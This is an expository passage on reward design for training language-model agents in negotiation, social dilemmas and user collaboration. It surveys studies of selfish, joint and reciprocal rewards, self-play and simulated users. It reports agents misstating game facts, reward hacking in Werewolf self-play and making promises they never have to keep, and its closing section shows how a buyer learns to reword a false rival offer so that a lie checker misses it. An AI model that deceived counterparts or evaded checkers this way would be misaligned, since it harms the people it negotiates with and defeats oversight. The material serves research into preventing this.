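If the agent's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperating always raises it by 2 (6 instead of 4 if the partner cooperates, 4 instead of 2 if the partner defects). The agent therefore cooperates whatever its partner does. A partner who notices this can defect every round and get 4 each time, while the agent gets 0.

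Under the egalitarian rule, the agent should cooperate with a cooperator, which makes the lower payoff 3 instead of 0, and defect against a defector, which makes it 1 instead of 0. This protects the agent from a known defector, but the players move simultaneously, so the agent has to guess its partner's move. A partner who fakes good intentions and then defects still gets 4. Two agents who expect each other to defect stay at 1 each, because neither can raise the lower payoff alone.

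Tennant and colleagues' duty-based reward penalises the agent for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. By itself, this rule favours neither cooperating nor defecting after the partner defected. If the agent keeps cooperating, a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 3.5 points a round, while the agent averages 1.5.

Adding the agent's own payoff to the norm fixes this. Suppose the penalty for defecting after the partner has cooperated is 3 points. Defecting then gains the agent 1 point but loses it 3, so it cooperates. After the partner has defected there is no penalty, so the agent defects to gain the extra point. An agent that looks only one round ahead will therefore play tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move. But between two such agents, a single accidental defection sets off alternating retaliation, in which each averages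 only 2 points per round.

In a repeated game, cooperation can be the better strategy even when only the agent's own payoff counts. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 every round, while one that always defects gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. With these payoffs, cooperating is better when the discount factor is above 1/3. What an agent learns from an own-payoff reward therefore depends on its partner and on whether the two will meet again.

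### Dividing a tent and a stove

The rules also lead to different ways of dividing items. Suppose an agent and its partner have to divide a tent and a stove. The agent values the tent at 6 and the stove at 4, and the partner values the tent at 8 and the stove at 7.

| Division | Agent | Partner | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes both | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes the tent, partner the stove | 6 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
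| Agent takes the stove, partner the tent | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Partner takes both | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its own payoff tries to keep both items. An agent rewarded for the total payoff gives both away, and one rewarded for the lower of the two payoffs takes the tent and leaves the stove. A norm of one item each allows either of the outcomes in the middle rows.

The own-payoff agent would rather have the stove than nothing, so a partner who convincingly refuses to give up the tent will get it. With the joint-total agent, a partner can gain by exaggerating. If the partner's true values were 3 and 2, claiming 8 and 7 would win it both items and cut the real total from 10 to 5. With the egalitarian agent, a partner can gain by understating. If the partner says the stove is worth only 3 to it, the third row now has the highest "lower payoff", 4, so the partner gets the tent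 and the agent drops from 6 to 4. Under the one-each norm, whoever claims the tent first keeps it.

During training, the simulation computes the reward from everyone's true values, so lies can't distort the calculation. They can still mislead the agent, which has to infer those values from what its partner tells it.

In the $50 bargain, the price doesn't affect the total, so a buyer rewarded for the joint total would have no reason to prefer $35 to $49 and would learn only to close the deal. The egalitarian rule favours $40, the own-payoff rule favours $30, and a norm against false claims allows any price reached honestly.

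### A fixed weight on the partner's payoff

A designer can also choose something between selfishness and full concern for the total. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, define the reward as

R = X + λY

where X is the agent's score, Y is the partner's, and λ runs from −1 (beat the partner) through 0 (ignore the partner) to 1 (maximise the total). With the tent and stove, the agent keeps both items if λ is below about 0.57, takes only the tent if λ is between 0.57 and 0.75, and gives both away above that.

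In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent always defects when the weight λ is below 1/3 and always cooperates when it is above 1/3. No fixed weight makes it treat cooperators and defectors differently within a round.

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on Deal-or-No-Deal in self-play with λ set to −1, 0 and 1. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself and then learned to imitate the dialogues that scored above average. With λ = 0, its average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 out of 10. With λ = 1, the combined score rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6 out of 19. With λ = −1, which makes the game strictly competitive, the model didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

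Nearly all of the improvement came from completing more games. The share of λ = 0 games with people that ended in a valid agreement rose from 13% before training to 76% afterwards. Among games that ended in agreement, scores against people showed no upward trend. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a competent negotiator would respond to the two rewards. The choice of λ did affect the style of conversation, as models rewarded for the total talked longer and often disclosed their exact values.

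### What self-interested training does in social dilemmas

A competent model may start out cooperative because it has learned human norms from its training data. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this cooperation survives reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play on three repeated games, using a version of GRPO that rewards each player for its own payoff. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, with neutral labels for the moves so that the models wouldn't recognise it, and a division game without messages.

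The third game, Trust-and-Split, involves conversation. In each round, the players divide ten coins. Each gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. Both send a message and then state how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. The game then reveals both hands, so a lie has consequences in later rounds.

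If both players are honest and the winner takes everything, one player scores 100 points in a round and the other scores 0, so each averages 50 in the long run. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

Training ended at the greedy payoff in all three games and for all model families. In the two division games, the Qwen models did better for a while before collapsing to it. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

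Rewarding the sum of both payoffs solved the problem only when the partner had the same reward. Piche and colleagues instead propose a method called Advantage Alignment. The table shows the average points per round for Qwen2.5-7B agents.

| Agent trained with | Partner trained with | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint total | Joint total | 49.9 | 49.9 |
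| Joint total | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint total | 44.9 | 37.1 |

### Making generosity conditional

Advantage Alignment keeps each agent's own payoff as the reward but changes how the agent learns from it. Ordinary training multiplies the update for an action at turn t by the agent's advantage. Advantage Alignment multiplies it by

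A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where A¹ is the agent's advantage, A² is the partner's, the sum covers all earlier turns k, and β sets the strength of the new term. Piche and colleagues take the formula from earlier work on small networks, which derived it by assuming that the partner tends to choose actions that pay the partner well.

The sum is positive if things have been going better than expected for the agent, and negative if they have been going worse. Suppose that giving up some coins has an advantage of −0.2 for the agent and +1 for the partner, and that β and γ are both 1. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +0.5, the multiplier is −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, and training reinforces the generous move. If they add up to −0.5, the multiplier is −0.7, and training discourages the move. The agent thus learns to be generous after good treatment but not after bad treatment, which a fixed λ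 cannot teach.

The trained agents followed a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent, rewarded only for its own payoff, against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, and it learned to cooperate because cooperation gave it the highest payoff. Against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, a new agent learned to take more and more of the coins, partly by misstating which hand wins.

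Without the new term (β = 0), every run ended in greedy play. The agents also practised against stored earlier versions of themselves, and when this practice was removed, they became greedy in the version of the division game that has no messages. The full method is still unreliable, since two of eight runs ended in greedy play. All three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3, with the same settings ended in malformed text. Training also requires both players' rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

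### Rewarding a norm

Tennant and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with four kinds of reward: its own payoff, a duty-based penalty, total welfare, and a mix of its own payoff and the duty-based penalty. Training with a moral reward could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

Of the two moral rewards, total welfare requires knowing both players' payoffs, which a deployed agent rarely sees, while the duty rule requires only a record of who did what. Likewise, a joint reward for the $50 buyer would require knowing the seller's $30 cost, while a norm against inventing a competing offer would require only checking whether the offer existed.

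*MoralReason* (2025) trained models with GRPO on written moral dilemmas instead of games. It reports that training on duty-based ethics raised a model's alignment score on unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.450, to 0.657. Training on utilitarian ethics also worked, but training on virtue ethics did not. A written dilemma has no partner who can take advantage of the answer, so these results don't show how a principled agent would fare in a negotiation.

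Telling a model about the moral stakes may not be enough to make it act on them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context, and found that they often failed to act on that context when doing so lowered their own payoff.

### Scoring the joint proposal

When a dispute has no payoff table, a judge can score the solution both sides agree on. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model discuss 1,100 dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that their partner is cheating. Each copy argued for one of two opposing goals, such as minimising cost or maximising quality. One copy learned while the other stayed frozen at the current version.

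After each exchange, GPT-4o-mini checked whether the two had settled on a concrete plan. If they had, the learning copy summarized the solution and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5. If they hadn't agreed after seven turns, the reward was 0. The score measures "collective agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. GRPO compared eight conversations about the same dilemma and updated the model only on its dialogue, so that it would learn to negotiate better, not just write better summaries.

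During training, the agreement rate on evaluation dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared final solutions in pairs.

| Comparison on conflict-resolution quality | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| Trained through negotiation, against untrained | 63.0% |
| Trained alone on the same ideal, against untrained | 41.8% |
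| Trained through negotiation, against trained alone | 72.8% |

These figures are for answers sampled with some randomness. With the most probable wording at each step, the negotiation-trained model won 57.1% of comparisons with the untrained one. Training a single model on the ideal made it worse at resolving conflicts, while training it through negotiation made it better. Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't test the opposing roles, the dilemmas and the dialogue separately, so it isn't clear which mattered.

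This reward encourages compromise because it depends on reaching agreement, so an agent can never gain by refusing a harmful plan. The judge doesn't score how well the solution serves each side, so an agent that drops its position at once can still earn a 5. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise.

One of their examples shows how a solution can sound better than it is. A therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model's answer is to guide the client towards a voluntary confession, with the stated benefits of freeing the innocent person and preserving the therapist's integrity. The judge preferred this to the untrained model's answer, but if the client refuses to confess, the conflict between confidentiality and justice remains.

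### Should a delegate serve only its principal?

Researchers disagree about whether a negotiating agent should give any weight to the other side's interests. Hua and colleagues argue that an agent acting for someone should put that person's interests first, and that ordinary assistant training works against this. Openness, agreeableness and eagerness for consensus are useful in an assistant, but they lead a negotiator to reveal private information and concede at the first resistance.

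Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), the source of the Calendar and Marketplace games, supports this view. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly all their tasks but often accepted poor prices or inconvenient meeting times. Microsoft found that telling them to act in the user's best interest helped but wasn't enough. The large gains that Liu and colleagues got from rewarding only the buyer's share also show how much value an untrained delegate can fail to secure for its user.

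The opposing view is that a practice that benefits one principal may be harmful when everyone adopts it. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which introduces the simulated markets AgenticPay, argues for developing agents that create value instead of redistributing it. It warns that negotiation bots deployed at scale could amplify collusion and price discrimination, but it does not present this as a measured result.

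The harm self-interested agents do to total welfare depends on what they are negotiating about. When only the price is at stake, a harder bargain moves money from one side to the other and leaves the total unchanged, unless the deal falls through. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that more deals fell through when a Qwen3-8B model trained in self-play. In one condition, sellers gained 0.15 on a normalised scale while buyers lost 0.22. Across the conditions with unequal information, total welfare fell by at most 0.14.

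When a negotiation covers several terms, a self-interested agent can even raise the two sides' combined payoff. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained sellers with 12 and 31 billion parameters. At one learning rate, buyers lost about 90% of what sellers gained, and joint welfare hardly changed. At three times that rate, buyers lost about half of what sellers gained, and joint welfare rose by about 0.04. These figures cover only scenarios that ended in a deal both before and after training, so they exclude any harm from lost deals.

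The strongest evidence for rewarding joint welfare comes from Piche and colleagues, whose self-interested agents ended up with 27.5 points each when nearly 50 was possible. The simplest remedy is to reward agents for the joint total, but in the same experiment agents rewarded this way got only 17.5 points against greedy partners, so no principal would want to use them in an open market.

The results for Advantage Alignment suggest that the two sides of this dispute disagree less than they appear to. An Advantage Alignment agent earns 26.2 against a greedy partner, slightly less than the 27.5 a greedy agent would earn. Against another Advantage Alignment agent, it earns 41.6, compared with 30.0 for a greedy agent. If those were the only two kinds of partner, a purely selfish principal would do better with Advantage Alignment once about one partner in ten used it. That estimate is rough because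 the scores varied a lot between runs. A greedy agent would also still earn the most against unconditional cooperators.

This works because the players meet repeatedly. Most negotiation training resets after each deal, so a buyer who angers a seller faces no consequences in later deals. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that such resets remove the pressure that produces social structure, and that giving all agents a shared reward removes the conflict that makes cooperation difficult. It proposes training in games where individual and collective interests conflict and reputations persist.

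Population effects can also hurt the selfish principal directly. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) found that a policy trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand.

Another option is to leave the agents self-interested and let them make binding agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops ways for language agents to negotiate and carry out their own contracts. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma first agree that a defector will pay the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. If someone enforces the payment, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the partner does, without any change to the agents' reward functions.

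For a one-off purchase, it is reasonable to reward the principal's payoff, subject to a norm against false claims. For repeated dealings, the evidence favours some form of reciprocity. Rewarding the joint total is safest when one designer controls both agents or the other party has no reason to take advantage.

### Collaborating with a user

A user who asks for help with an essay is usually in that last position, since the assistant has no competing interest. But the user may not have said, or even decided, what they want. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding each response by itself encourages an assistant to guess, because a complete answer looks more helpful than a question.

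Their method instead simulates what happens next. For each possible response, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

R = task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + engagement score

The task score measures the final document, program or answer. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write. Here λ sets the size of that penalty and is unrelated to the partner's payoff. A judge scores engagement from 0 to 1.

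In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model asks about such choices first. A judge that sees only the immediate response rates the original model's answer higher. The task score alone is 0 for both responses, because the first function is wrong and the second response doesn't contain one yet. Simulating two or three turns ahead gives the question a much higher reward.

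Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the original model and with a version instructed to ask clarifying questions. The table shows how the model trained with online direct preference optimization performed with simulated users.

| Measure | Original | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
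| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: engagement, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Programming: engagement, out of 100 | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics: engagement, out of 100 | 44 | 46 | 60 |

For documents, engagement improved far more than the text did. The formula allows this because perfect engagement is worth as much as a perfect result. A lively conversation that ends in a wrong answer (text penalty 0.2, engagement score 0.9) gets a reward of 0.7, the same as a dull one that ends in the right answer (text penalty 0.5, engagement score 0.2).

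A study with 201 people suggests the gains were real for writing tasks. Each participant wrote a document with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Of those who used the trained model, 57% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original. The trained model's users also finished about 10% faster. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given, a milder form of the repetitive questioning people reported with the instructed version.

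*CollabBench* (2026) divides the reward in a similar way for agents that work with a partner on a task. It scores the whole episode on how well the task went, and each step on qualities such as empathy and awareness of the partner. The step score combines a reward for communicating with a judgement of the communication's quality, so that an agent can't raise its reward just by talking more.

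## Choosing the conversation partner for training

Choosing the partner is part of designing the reward, because the reward for an utterance depends on how the partner reacts to it. Suppose the $50 buyer calls $33 its final offer. One seller with a $30 cost accepts, and the buyer receives a reward of 0.85. Another seller with the same cost takes offence and leaves, and the buyer receives 0. The reward formula is the same, but training against the first seller makes ultimatums more common, while training against the second makes them rarer.

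Lewis, Yarats and colleagues ran into this problem in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), one of the first projects to train negotiating agents on free text. They introduced the Deal-or-No-Deal game and collected 5,808 negotiations between people playing it. They trained a small network to imitate these people, then improved it by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the imitation model. The table gives average scores out of 10, with 0 for no deal.

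| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against its training partner, an imitation model, but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. When people agreed to a deal, the agent scored slightly higher than before reinforcement learning (6.4 instead of 6.2), so the loss came from failed negotiations. Lewis and colleagues observed that their reward-driven agents tended to repeat the same demand in new words. This worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often chose no deal over giving in, even though they also scored nothing without one.

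### A fixed model held to its limits

The simplest partner is a model that stays the same throughout training, so any change in the results comes from the agent. But the agent adapts to that model's habits, and models bargain differently from people and from one another.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared price negotiations by people and by language models. People opened near the middle of the bargaining range and settled there, at about $230,000, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to end up at $225,000, the seller's floor, whichever side they played. A buyer trained against such a seller could learn to expect the whole surplus every time. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had four models act out both sides of a dispute about a jersey bought online. The share of conversations ending in a walk-away ranged from near zero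 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 53% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Taking a hard line would probably look much safer to an agent that practised with Claude than to one that practised with Gemini.

Liu and colleagues guard against one kind of unrealistic behaviour by intercepting any seller reply that goes below cost or breaks the message format. The seller's instructions already forbid selling below cost, but language models don't reliably follow such instructions. Before training, the same model went over its own limit as the buyer in 10.4% of test negotiations.

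The $50 bargain shows what the buyer would learn without this check. Suppose three of four attempts end at $35, and in the fourth the seller mistakenly accepts the buyer's demand for a $20 price. The formula gives the fourth attempt (50 − 20)/20 = 1.5, which the training rule clips to 1. The group's average reward is 0.81, so GRPO gives the $20 demand an advantage of +1.73 and each $35 deal an advantage of −0.58. Training would push the buyer away from good deals and towards prices that a real seller with a $30 cost would refuse. With the check, the buyer gets no reward for the $20 demand unless it then makes an offer the seller can accept.

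Training on scenarios with no good deal would be even worse, because the buyer would learn to keep negotiating when it should walk away. If a seller whose cost is $60 mistakenly accepts $45, the buyer earns (50 − 45)/10 = 0.5, while walking away earns 0.

The check still lets the buyer exploit some quirks of the seller model, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that it forces the buyer to use genuine persuasion. A seller that drops to $31 whenever the buyer asks twice breaks no rule, and the buyer can still learn to ask twice. The check also needs a limit that a program can read. In the blanket scenario, no program could tell whether William had given in too easily.

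### Self-play and language drift

Self-play gives the agent a partner that improves at the same rate, without the need for a second model. But two copies that learn together can settle on wording that works between them and makes little sense to anyone else, a change researchers call language drift. In a negotiation over items such as hats, a reward based only on who gets what is the same whether or not a person could follow the conversation.

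Lewis and colleagues found that the agents' wording diverged from human language when both agents were updated. They therefore froze the partner, so that the agent being trained had to keep negotiating with a model that produced and interpreted language like the people in the dataset. They also made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

Some drift remained. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words people wrote, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on test conversations, though Lewis and colleagues note that this may partly reflect different decisions about what to say. One version of the agent, which also simulated possible continuations before it spoke, frustrated people because it often began a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In the human data, messages that start this way usually come at the end of a negotiation,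 so the agent may have learned that they make an offer more likely to succeed. Freezing the partner kept the language readable, but the agent could still exploit gaps in the partner's understanding of that language.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helps keep the agent's language understandable, much as the supervised updates do. Liu and colleagues trained without this penalty, but their buyer still had to use language that a frozen seller model could interpret.

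### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) went back to full self-play with much larger models. In its system, OMAR, a single model plays every participant in a conversation. At each turn, the model writes one utterance per role, using that role's private profile and the shared history. OMAR then adds all the utterances to the history together, as if everyone had spoken at the same time.

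OMAR uses PPO because the participants in a conversation affect each other's results, so the average of those results isn't a sensible baseline. It calculates advantages in two stages. The first treats each turn as a single step and carries the final reward back through the turns. The second uses each turn's advantage as the reward for the words within that turn. This reduces the noise from treating a long conversation as one string of words.

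Jiang and colleagues tested OMAR with two kinds of reward. In SOTOPIA scenarios, GPT-5 scored each participant on the seven dimensions at the end, and the combined score was that participant's reward. In Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers, players on the winning side received 1 and the others received 0. Players who left the game early got 75% of their reward.

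When goals conflict, the average score in self-play can't show much progress, because one copy's gain is the other's loss. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the trained 7-billion-parameter model in 100 conversations with its untrained version. The trained model scored higher than its opponent, and did better than a model trained with SOTOPIA-RL did against the same opponent. The gains were moderate on the dimensions that training had rewarded and larger on some it had not, such as seeking compromise. However, GPT-5 was the judge in both training and testing. In Werewolf, a trained 4-billion-parameter model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%.

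In one example of the learned behaviour, the agent offers to have fried chicken tonight and go to a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before then, so the agent never has to keep the promise. Self-play can't correct this because the partner is a copy of the same model and has never encountered a broken promise either.

Jiang and colleagues also report severe reward hacking. Someone always wins at Werewolf, so even if every player talks nonsense, one side earns the full reward and training reinforces what it said. Their models often repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages. To limit this, they began with supervised fine-tuning, which for Werewolf used games between expert human players. They also used GPT-5 to check whether each utterance was natural, showed some reasoning and followed the format, and an utterance that failed got no credit for a win. They stopped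 training when too many utterances failed the check or the model's choice of words became steadily more random.

Without these measures, training produced little of value. The paper describes its results as social intelligence emerging without human supervision, but the method needs human examples to start and a stronger model to check the language, a dependence that has changed little since 2017.

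### When the agent needs examples first

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning (a warm start) can also expose an agent to moves it would rarely try on its own. The Craigslist buyer in SocialRL (Microsoft) needed a warm start for this reason. It opened low in only 3% of games, and a low opening helped only if the buyer then held firm, but it usually conceded quickly. If it held firm after one low opening in ten, the two moves would occur together about once in 330 games, and ordinary variation between games would hide their benefit.

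Hua and colleagues also tried replacing the reward with a teacher, a trained specialist that corrects the model's own conversations word by word. This method also failed on Craigslist when it started from the untrained model, which suggests that the reward formula did not cause the failure.

Liu and colleagues' buyer did not need examples, perhaps because it was a larger model and varied its openings more, or because its seller responded better to the first low offers. The two projects differ in too many ways to tell. With little compute, a designer can test whether examples are needed by sampling a few hundred conversations from the starting model and checking whether any contain the desired behaviour and earn more reward as a result.

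If they do, it's probably better to skip the warm start. In Deal-or-No-Deal, the version that Hua and colleagues trained only by imitation got stuck in loops more often and failed to reach a deal in 4.5% of games, compared with 0.5% for the version trained with PPO.

### Mixing several kinds of partner

An agent that meets different partners can't rely on one partner's weakness. Suppose the buyer can either call $33 final or make a friendly offer of $37, which both the compliant seller and the proud one accept and which earns the buyer 0.65. The ultimatum is better against compliant sellers alone. If half the sellers walk away from ultimatums, however, it earns only 0.43 on average, and it beats the friendly offer only when more than 76% of sellers give in. A more skilled buyer could learn to tell the sellers apart from their first replies.

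Partners with the same price limits can still behave very differently. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) kept the economic limits fixed and changed only the emotion assigned to one party. Across five models, angry buyers drew larger concessions from sellers but rarely closed a deal, while happy buyers closed the most deals but won smaller concessions. A designer could vary the seller's mood in the same way without changing the reward formula. Using earlier versions of the agent as partners also adds variety, and it helped keep Piche and colleagues' agents from becoming greedy.

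The proportions of partner types in the training mixture matter as much as the reward formula. If 80% of the training sellers give in to ultimatums, the buyer will learn to issue ultimatums and will do badly in a market where only half of sellers give in. With GRPO, every attempt in a group should also face the same kind of partner. Otherwise, the buyer gets credit for drawing an easy seller.

Varying the prompts may also vary behaviour less than expected. Kwon and colleagues gave their models personality profiles that matched the distribution among the human participants, but the way the models' anger developed during a conversation still varied less from one conversation to the next than it did for people.

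### How simulated users differ from real ones

Agents meant for the public usually train with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of simulated users with real people. It uses 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps a customer with a booking or an order. In the study, 451 people played the customers, and then 31 models played the same customers with the same agent. The first four rows of the table compare people with GPT-4o, and the last row gives the highest rate for any simulator.

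| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Messages that switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |
| Tasks in which the agent succeeded | 63.6% | 77.8% |

Simulated customers also tended to volunteer names and order numbers at the start, and they complained less when something went wrong. If an agent always receives complete information, training gives it no incentive to learn to ask for it.

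Zhou and colleagues combine six kinds of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares the ratings that users give afterwards. For each behavioural measure, with M the model's value and H the human value, the similarity is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small test, a prompt describing the known differences made some features more humanlike but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

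Simulated users seem to make some tasks easier than real users do, and others harder. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared results on 18 of the retail tasks. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users. Part of that second gap may be chance, since the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated attempts each. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so an agent trained with simulated users might serve some groups worse than others.

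The strongest evidence about training comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which changed only the simulated user and kept the assistant, judges and algorithm the same. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real users had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

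On an automated benchmark built from real conversations, adding personas to the role-playing prompt raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 55.4% to 61.3%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator brought the win rate to 68.4%, and training with a larger fine-tuned one brought it to 75.0%. Making the role-playing model larger brought no clear gain. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar result for search. Its default simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and changing the model's weights closed a gap that prompting could not.

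Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a good simulator, however. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators, all fine-tuned to behave like users or other people. They scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the study's index, below most general models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. Suh and colleagues' simulator had an easier task because it was trained on the same kind of open-ended chat that it simulated. A model prompted to play the user can still be useful. Wu and colleagues trained their collaborative writing assistant with a prompted GPT-4o-mini as the user, and real writers preferred the result.

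These studies are about assistants, and their findings may not carry over to bargaining or conflict. In the jersey dispute, Kwon and colleagues found that models expressed more anger than people did, the opposite of the excessive politeness in customer service. Making every simulated partner ruder would therefore improve customer service simulations but worsen simulations of disputes like this one.

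### Practising on people

Training with people avoids the problem of simulating them, but it takes many conversations. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained needed about 30,000 negotiations, and each batch of 512 had to finish before the next could start. The early batches would also expose people to a badly trained agent, and paid participants may not bargain as they would with their own money.

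It is more practical to collect human conversations once and fine-tune a partner on them. Lewis and colleagues did this, and their agent still learned tactics that drove people away. Two copies of their imitation model reached agreement 87.9% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the human pairs in their dataset. Before using such a partner for training, a designer could repeat the same demand to it several times and check whether it walks away as often as people do.

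## When the reward pays for deception and flattery

If a false statement leads the other party to concede more, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the statement was true, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it. The same applies to flattery when the reward depends on approval. The algorithm reinforces whatever preceded a good result, so the agent only has to produce such statements occasionally, with or without any intention to deceive.

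### What an invented rival offer is worth

Suppose the $50 buyer and the $30 seller would settle honestly at $40. If the buyer falsely claims that another shop has offered the same product for less, the seller comes down to $35. The lie raises the buyer's reward, its share of the surplus, from 0.50 to 0.75. In a GRPO group with two honest attempts and two lying ones, the lies get an advantage of +1 and the honest attempts get −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if the lie had saved the buyer only ten cents.

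Now suppose a checker catches a fraction q of the lies, and the designer subtracts a penalty F each time. Lying stops paying when qF is greater than 0.25, so the penalty has to exceed 0.25/q. If the checker also wrongly flags a fraction f of honest conversations, the honest buyer loses fF on average, and the condition becomes

F > 0.25 / (q − f)

The last two columns of the table assume that the checker flags 2% of honest conversations.

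| Lies caught | Penalty needed, no false alarms | Penalty needed, 2% false alarms | Honest buyer's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 2.50 | 3.13 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 8.33 | 0.33 |

A checker that catches half the lies can deter lying with a moderate penalty. One that catches 5% needs a penalty more than eight times as large as the reward for the best possible deal, and false alarms then reduce an honest buyer's reward by a third. Some training set-ups also rule out large penalties. Liu and colleagues clip rewards to between −1 and 1, so a caught lie could lower the buyer's reward by at most 1.75, from 0.75 to −1. Even without false alarms, their checker would have to catch more than one lie in seven to deter lying.

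The detection rate is also likely to fall during training. Suppose the penalty is 0.6 and the checker catches one of the two lies in the GRPO group. The rewards are then 0.75 for the lie it missed, 0.15 for the lie it caught, and 0.50 for each honest attempt. The advantages are +1.29, −1.52, +0.12 and +0.12. Lying gets a slightly lower average reward than honesty, but training strongly reinforces the lie the checker missed. If the buyer learns to replace "the shop on Main Street has it for $33" with "I've seen it for less elsewhere", and the checker then catches only 40% of lies, the expected penalty falls to 0.24 and lying again has a higher expected reward than honesty.

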